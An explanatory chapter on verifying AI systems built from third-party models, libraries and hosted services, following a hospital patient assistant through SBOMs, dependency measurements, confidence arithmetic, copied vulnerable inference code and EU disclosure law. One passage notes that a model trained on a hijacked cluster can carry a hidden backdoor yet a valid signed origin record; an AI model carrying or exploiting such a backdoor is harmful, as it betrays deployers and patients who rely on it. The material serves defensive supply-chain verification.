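# Verifying AI systems built from third-party APIs, libraries and toolchains

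## What AI systems are assembled from and what end-to-end verification requires

One organisation rarely builds a whole AI system. A hospital or bank typically buys access to a language model from one company, copies free software from several others, rents a filter or a search service, and writes a fairly small amount of its own code to connect them. A component is any part that someone can supply or change separately: a library, model, prompt, filter, index, tool or hosted service. The supply chain is all the software, models, data and services that produce, transform and serve the system, along with the organisations behind them. End-to-end verification means establishing that the whole system, as it now runs, has a stated property. Showing that the parts had the property when somebody tested them is a weaker result, and much of the difficulty of verification is in getting from that result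 to one about the whole running system.

This arrangement is fairly recent. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in early machine learning, a single organisation collected the data, trained the model and evaluated it. Organisations outsourced data labelling first. Outsourcing accelerated after 2022, when general-purpose language models made it cheap to start from somebody else's model. Hopkins and colleagues see this as healthy because specialists do each job better and at lower cost. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to count the organisations involved. Starting from 36 model providers, they searched more than 13,000 public documents and found about 9,700 organisations with some AI-related tie to another, or 4,520 after dropping those that hardly appear. Private deals leave no public document, and the map is densest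 around the big providers, so it could easily miss a small firm that sells booking software to hospitals.

### One message through a hospital assistant

A hospital might build an assistant to answer the messages patients send through its online portal. The hospital is the deployer, because it combines other companies' models and services into a system and puts that system to use. The companies that supply them are providers. A patient might ask the assistant whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets, and whether she can move Thursday's appointment.

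Her message first reaches the harness, the hospital's own software around the model, which sets the prompt, memory, settings and tools. The harness passes her text to an embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. The embedding model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The hospital runs a copy on its own server using an inference engine, a program that loads a model's weights and executes them efficiently. An outside open-source project maintains this engine. The harness then compares the numbers for her message with a search index, which holds the same sort of numbers for the hospital's leaflets and procedures, and retrieves the closest passages.

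The harness then sends the instructions, passages and message as one prompt to a large language model that a provider hosts on its own machines. The model's output includes a structured request for free appointment slots. The harness forwards that request to a booking tool run by another company and sends the slots back to the model, which finishes the reply. A safety filter from yet another company then passes or blocks the reply. If the reply passes, the patient reads it in the portal a few seconds after she sent her message.

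| Component | Who controls it | What that party can see | What that party cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, prompts and search index | The hospital | Everything it sends out and gets back | The inside of the hosted model, filter and booking tool, or when they change |
| Embedding model | Its developer made it; the hospital keeps a copy | The developer knows the training data and method | Who runs copies, and for what |
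| Inference engine | Open-source maintainers | All of the engine's source code | The hospital's settings and results |
| Hosted language model | The model provider | The weights, the serving software, the traffic its contract lets it inspect | Where the passages came from, and what the filter did to the reply |
| Safety filter | The filter vendor | Its own rules, and the text it receives | Which model wrote the text, and from what instructions |
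| Booking tool | The booking company | The request and the calendar | The conversation behind the request |

No row covers the whole path. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, generalize this point. They say that each party sees and controls roughly what it manages itself, and that typically nobody observes all the components and their interactions. In their example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a rented classifier labels this a crisis, an open-weight model writes a response to a crisis, and her passing complaint ends up as a formal report on file. They also point out that the number of components depends on who is counting. A content-moderation service looks like one component to its customer, but the company that runs it sees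 a model, several filters and a review queue.

Hopkins and colleagues note that a developer usually knows its direct suppliers, and sometimes their suppliers, but not how suppliers further up the chain interact. Suppose the hospital buys the filter as an independent check on the language model that writes its replies, but the vendor built the filter on that same model. The filter may then share the model's blind spots, and neither contract has to mention the overlap.

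Real hospitals run chains like this one. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 clinicians at a large Dutch academic hospital through 919 messages in 2024. The hospital's electronic records system came from the American company Epic. Inside it, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo sorted each incoming message into one of four categories chosen by Epic, and GPT-4 drafted a reply through Microsoft's cloud. A team of medical and technical experts wrote the prompts. The clinicians who used the drafts could not see these prompts, and an agreement with Epic bars the researchers from publishing them. Clinicians did have to review every draft before sending it, a safeguard that the assistant in the example above lacks.

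According to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025), hundreds of institutions had adopted the drafting tool that UC San Diego Health began using in 2023. Newer assistants answer patients directly. One, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart*, explains test results and guides patients towards booking. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Epic began letting its AI agents carry out tasks in other companies' applications. This adds outside tools to the chain, much like the booking tool here.

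### Why the parts are opaque

The hospital gets other people's software mainly through libraries and APIs. A library is code that a developer copies into a program and calls from there. The inference engine is a library, and anyone can open its files. An API, or application programming interface, is a fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. The hospital uses the hosted model, the filter and the booking tool through APIs. It sends text to an address and gets text back, while the code and weights stay with the supplier.

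Either way, the hospital's engineers need to know very little about the inside, and that is deliberate. Parnas (1972) set out this principle, called information hiding, in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*. The paper's example is a small program that rotates each line of a text so that every word in turn comes first, then lists all the rotations alphabetically. Most programmers would draw a flowchart and make each step a module, but every module must then know how the lines are stored in memory, so changing the storage format means rewriting them all. Parnas preferred to give storage its own module, which the other modules could reach only through calls such as "return this character of this word of this line". Changing the format then means rewriting only that module. Each module hides one design decision, and its interface, in Parnas's words, "was chosen to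 reveal as little as possible about its inner workings". Parnas considered it a design error that one of the paper's own modules guaranteed the order of its results, because the other programs could have worked without that guarantee.

Opacity is the inability of a person who relies on a component to see what it contains, how it works or when it changes. It is largely a consequence of modular design, which is useful. Parnas expected modules to let separate groups work with little communication and to allow drastic changes to one module without changes to the others. A hospital gets these benefits when it rents a language model without employing anyone who could train one.

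But verification was easier in Parnas's setting for two reasons. His modules hid decisions from colleagues on the same project, who could open the file if something went wrong, whereas the hospital cannot open the provider's model. His interfaces also specified what came back, so a request for the third character had only one correct answer. A language model's API fixes the format of the request and the response but almost nothing about the content. A provider can therefore put a different model behind the same interface and change every answer the hospital's patients receive without breaking any of the interface's rules.

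More openness helps with some components. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a Brussels hospital that runs its clinicians' assistant on its own server, and lists the components: the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, the inference engine vLLM, the gateway LiteLLM, a Microsoft search index for internal documents, and Epic's surrounding records system. Unlike a customer of a hosted model, the hospital decides when the model changes. The server cost $400,000, though Griot and colleagues think smaller models on hardware costing under $50,000 would do for many tasks. Every component listed still comes from an outside supplier, and Neumann and Singh observe that an open model can sit inside wrappers and infrastructure that remain opaque.

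Most organisations seem to know less about their systems than the Brussels hospital does. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British white paper from Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, found that 78% of workshop participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey had only 18 respondents from 13 organisations, so the figure represents about fourteen people and is weak evidence by itself.

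### How much software lies underneath

A dependency is anything a component needs to work, and a transitive dependency is a dependency of a dependency. The inference engine that the hospital's engineers choose needs a numerical library, which in turn needs a dozen smaller packages written by people the engineers have never heard of. A package manager is a program that follows these chains and installs whatever it finds.

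Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, measured the dependencies of a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages. The projects and packages together contain about 392 million lines of code. The 48 projects account for 82.6 million of those lines, so for every line an operator chooses, dependencies add nearly four more. Shared infrastructure, such as the software that packages and monitors programs, makes up 51 million of the 82.6 million.

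Cesarano and Monperrus listed the jobs that an AI system needs software for, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a language model propose open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, documented its use in production, and they made sure that every job had at least one project. The result is a plausible complete stack, but nobody runs that exact system. The total includes code that the hospital would not need, since it trains no models. It also omits software that the hospital does use, because it counts only open-source code and so excludes the hosted model, the commercial filter and the booking tool. The researchers did not follow transitive dependencies for C and C++ projects, and their graph leaves out things that a program loads only when it runs, such as graphics drivers. The figures are best taken as an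 order of magnitude, which is enough to show that there is more code than any hospital will read.

An organization that builds an AI system cannot safely ignore the code it did not choose. In early 2026, attackers used a compromised dependency to get into LiteLLM's build process and published a release that stole cloud credentials.

### Readable parts, trained parts and four gaps

Software engineers already have tools for handling large numbers of components, but Cesarano and Monperrus argue that AI adds a different kind of component. Some parts of an AI system are symbolic, such as scripts, prompt templates, configuration files and container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run). A person can read these, compare two versions line by line, or regenerate them from source. Model weights and everything derived from them are trained. Their behaviour comes from data and a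 partly random optimisation, and a person cannot tell what the model will do by inspecting the weights.

The hospital has the embedding model's weights on its own disk, so it can copy them and compute their hash, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes. But it cannot tell from the weights how the model will rank a leaflet on ibuprofen. It doesn't have the hosted language model's weights at all.

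Cesarano and Monperrus use this difference to derive four properties that ordinary software supply chains provide fairly well and AI supply chains do not. They call these shortfalls "gaps".

Verifiability is the ability to check independently that a component is what its producer says it is. With ordinary software, an outsider can often rebuild a program from source and compare hashes. With a trained model, two runs of the same training procedure give different weights, so mismatched hashes don't show that the model was tampered with. If an attacker takes over a training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor, the model file can still carry a valid signed record of its origin.

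Versioning is the ability to pin a set of components that work together and to return to that set later. Behavioural coupling, where one component depends on how another behaves, makes this difficult because no version file records the dependence. The hospital's search index is valid only for the embedding model that produced its numbers, and its prompts suit the behaviour of one language model. If the provider replaces that language model, the hospital cannot restore the old one, even though it can roll back its own components.

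Observability means that a change in behaviour shows up in the system's monitoring and that someone can trace it to a cause. Ordinary software tends to produce an error message when it fails. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a search-based assistant whose answers get worse during the same two weeks that its operators rebuild the index, tighten the filter and edit the prompt. Response times and error rates look normal, and the operators first learn of the problem from users' complaints.

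Traceability means being able to list everything that went into a component and everything made from it. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found over a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train many image generators, and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. No software tracked which models had been trained on the dataset, so nobody could automate the search for them.

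The argument for the gaps is conceptual. The 48-project measurement counts packages and lines but does not test how often any of the four properties fails in practice. The claim about training is the best supported of the four because it rests on known sources of randomness in hardware and software. The claim that mainstream serving software cannot tag each answer with the components that produced it describes the tools of April 2026, and better tools could make it outdated.

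### Verification, validation and testing

People use "verification" and "validation" loosely, and a supplier may use both for the same work. The *verification* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition from the international standard ISO 9000, which defines verification as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils specified requirements. NIST's *validation* entry, from the same standard, replaces "specified requirements" with the requirements for a specific intended use. In the online systems-engineering reference SEBoK, *Verification (glossary)* defines verification as "The system was built right", and *Validation (glossary)* defines validation as "The right system was built".

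Suppose the hospital requires that the assistant never tell a patient to change the dose of a prescribed medicine. An assistant that answers every message with "please phone the ward" meets this requirement, so it passes verification, but it fails validation because patients wanted answers. An assistant can also pass validation and fail verification, if patients love it but once in several thousand messages it tells someone to halve a dose.

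Testing means running the system on chosen inputs and examining the outputs. It is one source of evidence for verification, along with reading the code, analysing it automatically and proving theorems about it. A University of Washington (2014) lecture quotes Edsger Dijkstra's point from 1970 that testing can reveal bugs but never show that none are left. It also quotes Donald Knuth, who warned readers of one program that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it". Nobody can review the weights of a trained component the way they review code, so nearly all the evidence for such components comes from tests.

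A test small enough for a hospital to run can miss a substantial failure rate. At the Dutch hospital, the team tried each version of its prompts on at least 20 old patient messages per category. If 20 drafts had all come back clean, that would have ruled out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence and assuming the old messages resemble new ones. A system that fails 14% of the time still gets through 20 messages without a failure about one time in twenty. Six physicians then worked with the tool for three months in a dummy environment before any patient's message reached it. Even so, the team tested only one assembly of the system, at one time.

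### Six links and their arithmetic

The hospital's tests covered particular components in a particular state. To conclude from these tests that the running system has property P (the rule about doses), a verifier needs six further statements.

1. The component list is complete. If the records vendor has placed a classifier in front of the assistant and nobody has written it down, no one has tested its effect. The usual evidence is a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components, versions and suppliers.
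2. Each part is what its supplier says it is. The embedding model on the server is the one its developer released, and no one has tampered with the packages under the inference engine.
3. The toolchain preserved the tested model. The toolchain is the software that turns a trained model into a running one, and it can alter the numbers on the way. The Brussels hospital runs its model at reduced precision to save computing power, so a score that someone measured at full precision carries over only if the reduction did no harm that matters.
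4. The hosted service runs the tested model. The hospital sees a name in the API's response, and the provider decides what stands behind the name.
5. The parts' properties combine. A model that behaves well alone and a filter that works well alone can still fail as a pair.
6. Nothing relevant has changed since. Silent updates, which alter behaviour without any public notice tied to a version and a date, are the obvious threat, and the hospital's own staff edit prompts too.

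If the tests were sound and all six statements hold, P holds. How confident can the verifier be that all six do? Say that the evidence for each justifies 95% confidence. If the links fail independently of one another, the confidences multiply:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.735

Six links that each look solid give 73.5% together, or roughly one chance in four that at least one is broken.

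The verifier can set a lower bound on overall confidence without assuming that the links fail independently. The chance that at least one link fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, here 6 × 5% = 30%, so overall confidence is at least 70%. It is that low only if no two links can fail at once. Shared causes of failure raise it, because failures that occur together add less to the chance that at least one link fails. For example, if the provider reconfigures its service, the statement about the hosted model and the statement that nothing has changed fail together. If all six links always fail together, overall confidence is 95%.

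Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both calculations to part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The fragment concerned cyberattacks and had seven probabilities to fill in. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% in each of the seven. With lower illustrative values, between 60% and 90% for the three claims that rest directly on evidence, multiplication gave 20% for the conclusion and the lower bound was zero. The sum of doubts is exact when failures are mutually exclusive, and the product is exact when they are independent; the paper mistakenly describes the sum as exact for independent failures. For the hospital's six links, an overall 95% requires about 99.2% each.

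These percentages are degrees of belief, which Barrett and colleagues found hard to assign credibly, and no reference table gives the probability that a component list is complete. The calculation also measures confidence in the argument, which can be lower than the confidence P deserves, because a system may obey the rule about doses even if its component list is incomplete. The calculation can also overstate confidence, because the six links take the original tests for granted. Including the tests as a seventh factor at 95% lowers the product to 69.8% and the guaranteed minimum to 65%.

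Even so, total confidence can never exceed confidence in the least certain of the six. Suppose the hospital has 99% confidence in five of them but only 60% in the sixth, because it has only the provider's word for what the hosted service runs. If failures are independent, total confidence is 57%. Perfect evidence on the other five would raise it only to 60%.

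## Listing the components, including undocumented ones

Verifying the assistant starts with its bill of materials, a list of its components. The list is called an SBOM if it covers only software, and an AIBOM if it also covers models and datasets. Engineers usually make it with a generator, a program that scans a project and writes the list. *sbom-unifier* (2026) sorts SBOMs by the stage they describe: design, source, build or runtime. Source SBOMs, which describe the code in a repository, are widely used, but the running system that handles the patient's message can contain components not recorded in the repository.

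### Five places to look

The hospital's engineers can start from their own code and work outwards.

1. Declared dependencies. The harness has a manifest, a file that names the packages its engineers chose, perhaps fifteen of them. Manifests are often vague about versions. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found no explicit version for 74.4% of the packages it detected.
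2. Resolved dependencies. The package manager works out everything those fifteen packages need and writes a lockfile, which pins each package, direct or transitive, to one exact version. The fifteen names may become several hundred.
3. Files in the built image. The hospital ships the harness as a container image, which also holds operating-system packages, graphics libraries and anything an engineer copied in by hand. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public library of such images. Some 51% contained manually installed packages, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of those installations.
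4. Files fetched at run time. When the inference engine first starts, it may download the embedding model's weights and sometimes code that comes with them. The engineers can start the image with the network cut off to see what fails, then reconnect it and log every download.
5. Remote services. The firewall's log shows which outside addresses the assistant contacts. The engineers match each address to a supplier and a contract.

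The useful findings come from comparing the five results. A package that is in the image but not in the lockfile needs an explanation, and so does an address that no contract covers. Both kinds of log record only what happened while logging was on. If the harness switches to a backup language model when the main one is down, a log from a day without an outage won't show the backup, so the engineers should also read the configuration and cause an outage in a test environment.

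### How far the generators disagree

Different tools give different results even when reading a lockfile, which is the easy part. In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) tested three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. They installed each project afresh to get an up-to-date lockfile, matched packages that the tools had listed under different names, and measured the share of the lockfile's packages that each tool listed.

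| Generator | JavaScript packages listed | Rust packages listed | Result when there is no lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Nearly complete for JavaScript if installation succeeds; 3.2% for Rust |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty list |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty list |

The low JavaScript figures are not as bad as they look, because Syft and Trivy leave out development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to build and test a program but that do not run in the finished product. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. In projects that used either of two other package managers, however, it listed both kinds. Trivy was designed to exclude development packages but still listed some of their dependencies.

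A list of production packages is enough if the hospital only wants to know what code can handle a patient's message. To find out who could slip code into the harness, it also needs to list the development packages, because build tools can alter the program they build, as in the attack on LiteLLM.

The empty lists are more worrying. Syft and Trivy list nothing without a lockfile, and someone who files the empty result could easily think the program has no dependencies.

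The tools also had problems with package names and suppliers. In one project, Syft wrote "@hot-loader/react-dom" where the other two tools wrote "react-dom", so searching for known vulnerabilities by package name could give different results. None of the three tools filled in the supplier field, although the US government has listed it among the minimum elements of an SBOM since 2021. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences, and traced many of the failures to poor metadata in the scanned projects.

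Prado and colleagues did not test Python, the language of most AI software. An older paper, *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024), lists generators that ignored the lockfile, skipped packages without a pinned version, or guessed the version. Results also vary between releases of the same tool. According to *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025), Trivy before version 0.59.1 omitted packages marked as development packages in one kind of Python lockfile. A cautious hospital would run two generators on both the repository and the finished image, investigate every difference, and record each tool's version and settings with its output.

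### An entry for the embedding model

The short AIBOM entry below describes the hospital's embedding model in CycloneDX, one of the two main formats. The names and values are invented, and the hash is shortened.

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "clinic-embed-base",
  "version": "4f1c2a9",
  "supplier": { "name": "Example Embeddings" },
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9b1e07..." }],
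  "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } }],
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "task": "sentence-similarity",
      "datasets": [{ "type": "dataset", "name": "not disclosed" }]
    },
    "considerations": {
      "technicalLimitations": ["No published test on drug names"]
    }
  }
}
```

The hospital can use this entry to confirm that the file on its server is still the one it recorded, but only a signature would show that the file came from the model's developer. If the developer withdraws the model, the hospital can find every system that uses it. The entry does not record that the search index depends on this model.

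CycloneDX comes from the security foundation OWASP. The other main format, SPDX, comes from the Linux Foundation and added a profile for AI in version 3.0.

| What the list must hold | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model | A component with a model card nested inside it | An AI package with its own set of fields |
| Training data | Listed in the model card or referenced from it | A separate dataset entry, linked by a "trained on" relationship |
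| Risks | Free text on limitations, ethics and fairness | Limitations, a graded safety risk, autonomy, use of sensitive personal data |
| Hosted services | A dedicated list, with addresses and data flows | No dedicated entry type |
| Known gaps | Can mark part of the list incomplete or unknown | Can mark a relationship incomplete, or make no assertion |

CycloneDX suits the hospital's assistant better because the language model, the filter and the booking tool are all hosted services. SPDX is better for a question like the one about LAION-5B, because its separate dataset entries make it easy to find every model linked to one dataset. With either format, a supplier can still leave fields blank.

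### How much model publishers write down

Publishers leave most of the AI-specific fields blank. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, studied models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. They selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from a snapshot of 2.9 million and ran OWASP's generator on each. The generator turns what the publisher has written into a CycloneDX file and scores it out of 100.

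The mean score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Even these scores are inflated, because a fifth of the available points are for basic fields that every file had, such as the format's name and the file's serial number. Only 39% of the files named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had anything on safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text.

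The generator probably caused some of the gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe because many publishers write one. Erfan and colleagues warn that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. The figures for datasets and limitations are more reliable, since the tool evidently can find those when they exist.

Of the models that came with both a research paper and a named dataset, 49% had documented limitations, compared with 7% of models that came with neither. This pattern could help a hospital choose a model.

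### Components missing from the records

An undocumented module is a component that affects the system but is either missing from its records or listed without an explanation of what it does. The hospital can search for modules it doesn't know exist, test those it knows about but has no explanation for, and negotiate with suppliers that keep modules secret. It will need to do all three.

Unknown modules are often embedded in other products. In July 2026 the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) searched the program file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for readable text and found "Bun v1.4.0" and the names of 563 source files. Bun runs JavaScript, and its newest tagged release at the time was 1.3.14. An engineer who checked only Bun's release page would not have known that version 1.4.0 was already running on people's machines.

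LiteLLM, the gateway that the Brussels hospital uses, raises the same problem. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* describes two flaws that the security company Check Point found. One let users with minimal privileges take over the gateway, and version 1.83.9 fixed both. Check Point also told security teams to look for copies inside other platforms and internal tools, because an organisation can be running LiteLLM without having installed it.

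The embedding model is on the list, but its developer has not said what data it was trained on. Tests can partly make up for this. The hospital can take a few hundred old patient questions, have a pharmacist choose the right leaflet for each, and count how often the model retrieves it. This gives a success rate for similar questions, but doesn't show which other questions the model would fail on.

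Withheld modules are usually on the supplier's side of an API. A language-model provider may put its own system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of the hospital's. It may also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and use routing software to send some requests to a smaller, cheaper model. The hospital can still list such modules by recording when it asked about them and what the supplier answered. A later verifier then knows that there is a gap and how big it might be.

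### Copied code

A programmer who copies a file from one project into another creates a dependency that no manifest or lockfile records. *ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) traces a serious flaw that spread this way through the inference engines of several organisations.

The flaw involved ZeroMQ, which passes messages between programs over a network, and pickle, Python's standard way of turning an object into bytes and back. Pickle can run code while it unpacks an object, so a program that unpacks pickled messages from strangers lets them run commands on its machine. In 2024 the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack did this with unauthenticated ZeroMQ messages, and Meta soon replaced pickle. Oligo then found nearly the same code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, Modular's Max Server, vLLM and SGLang. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with the words "Adapted from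 vLLM".

If the hospital had run SGLang with a perfect SBOM, searching it for vLLM when the vLLM flaw became public in May 2025 might have found nothing, because copying a file from vLLM does not add vLLM to SGLang's dependencies. cdxgen tries to detect copied libraries by looking for file names that contain a name and a version number. It gives these matches its lowest confidence score, and it would miss a copied file with an ordinary name.

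The repairs were uneven. Lumelsky lists vLLM as fixed, but The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that vLLM's developers left the flaw in the old engine and made a safe new engine the default. A hospital that had switched back to the old engine would still have been exposed despite having the right version number. As of November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve had none.

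Oligo, which sells a product that detects this sort of attack, found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but that count doesn't show how many of them an attacker could have used. The copying is easy to confirm because the code is public. This also lets the hospital protect itself with fairly little effort, by searching the engine's source for the dangerous function instead of searching its SBOM for a package name.

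### Code that nobody has read

AI agents can now write code much faster than people can read it. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and works at Anthropic, its owner, used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, mainly to get rid of memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he supervised up to 64 copies of Claude as they ported 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. At their fastest they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, and the final change added just over a million lines. Reading those lines at 400 an hour, which is brisk for careful review, would take one person about 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work.

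Two checks replaced human reading. The first was review by other copies of Claude. Two copies checked each file for faults, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning of the copy that wrote them. They found real faults, including memory that the program would have freed twice. But the reviewers were the same model as the writer, so they may well have missed some of the same kinds of fault.

The other was Bun's existing test suite, with about 60,000 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks on Linux. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the old and new versions. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

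Andrew Kelley, who created Zig and had fallen out with the Bun project, did not think this was enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be trusted to check a million unreviewed lines of Rust. Sumner's own figures partly support this objection. The new version fixes 128 bugs that the last Zig release shipped with despite the suite. The translation also introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed.

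Several of the regressions involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, a check called an assertion always evaluates the expression inside it. Claude chose a Rust version that is removed from release builds, along with the expression inside it. In one place that expression included a step the program needed, so the code worked in debug builds but not in the builds that users would get. Another mistake cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

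Tests are fairly good evidence that a translated program behaves like the original, because the original shows what the new program should do and a large suite compares the two across a wide range of inputs. Tests are much weaker evidence about inputs that nobody thought of, and poor evidence that a program does nothing extra. Gergely adds in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a project like this needs an extremely robust test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

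A hospital whose engineers ask an agent to write the harness from scratch has no old version to compare it with. If the agent also writes the tests, it can misunderstand the rule about doses the same way in both, and every test will pass. Somebody who understands the rule should at least write the tests for it, even if nobody reads the rest of the code. An SBOM would be little help here. Rust replaced nearly all of Bun's Zig code, but the SBOM of a product that bundles Bun might show only a new version number.

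### What the law makes suppliers disclose

The European Union has the most detailed rules, although some important ones do not apply yet. Its AI Act treats whoever builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name as that system's provider. The hospital would therefore probably be legally the provider of its assistant, even though it only deploys other companies' models.

Under paragraph 4 of the current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The wording has explicitly mentioned AI models since July 2026. An assistant that only moves appointments is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that ranks patients by urgency or advises them on medicines might, for instance if it counts as a medical device.

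People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so the maintainers of the hospital's inference engine owe the hospital nothing. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page says only that such developers should be encouraged to publish model cards and data sheets. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, but a small embedding model may not count as one, in which case its developer has no duty to the hospital either.

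Under paragraph 2, when a customer puts an ordinary AI system to a high-risk use, the original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This is close to what a verifier would ask for. However, the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

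The hosted language model comes under Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since August 2025, whether or not the customer's system is high-risk. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, licence and, where applicable, the type and origin of its training data. It does not list system prompts, filters or routing, so a provider can comply fully without disclosing any of them.

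The hospital cannot rely on the high-risk rules for about another year. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

When the rules do apply, suppliers and customers may disagree about what they require. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that the Act doesn't specify what information the written agreement must cover. Schnurr sees some benefit in this flexibility but worries that suppliers who find the duty unclear or excessive will refuse to serve high-risk customers at all, including in medicine. An AI agent may also call an outside web service whose provider has no contract with the hospital and doesn't know that the service has become part of a high-risk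 system. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to the series in which the paper appeared. Both have an interest in light duties for suppliers, but the problem with web services is real regardless of that interest.

A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require an SBOM for software products on the EU market from December 2027. The SBOM need only cover top-level dependencies, and the manufacturer does not have to publish it. Such a list would leave out more than half the packages in the reference stack that Cesarano and Monperrus measured. Prado and colleagues point out that the SBOM standards never define which dependencies to list, so whether a manufacturer complies could depend on which SBOM generator it uses.

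Elsewhere governments mostly offer advice. In 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a draft that would expand the American minimum elements for an SBOM to include licences, file hashes and the stage at which the SBOM was made. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises organisations to require an AIBOM and an SBOM from their AI suppliers, to put security requirements into contracts, and to keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. The US National Security Agency and agencies in six other countries co-issued this guidance.

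For now, most of what the hospital learns will come from its contracts. It could reasonably ask the filter vendor which model the filter is built on, what failures the vendor already knows about and how much notice it gives before a change. It could also ask for the right to run its own tests, since some terms of service restrict them. A large health system is more likely to get these answers than a single clinic. Customers do sometimes change vendors over trust or compliance problems. In the survey by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, 28% of participants' organisations had done so, though that is only about five of 18 respondents.

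### Suppliers' reasons for secrecy

Suppliers have decent reasons to withhold information. A prompt that took months to refine is easy to copy, and the AI Act protects trade secrets. Attackers can use a filter vendor's published rules to evade the filter, and a full component list to work out which known flaws to try. A written list of known failures could also become evidence in a lawsuit, so a company's lawyers may prefer that the company not write one.

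These are mainly objections to publication, which the hospital rarely needs. It needs to know which model the filter is built on to judge whether the filter is an independent check on the language model, and the vendor can disclose that in confidence. The hospital can also find out when the provider's system prompt changes without seeing the prompt. The provider could mix the prompt with a secret random string and share the hash of the result, which would change whenever the prompt did and reveal practically nothing about the wording. The hospital would have to trust the provider to compute the hash honestly.

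The worry about lawsuits is harder to address, because a confidential document can still come out in court. But the hospital cannot protect patients from a failure that the vendor knows about but doesn't disclose, and in a medical setting that seems to matter more.

Confidential disclosure prevents recipients from sharing the information. For example, other hospitals with the same drafting tool could not check the Dutch hospital's unpublished prompts.

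### Who feels responsible

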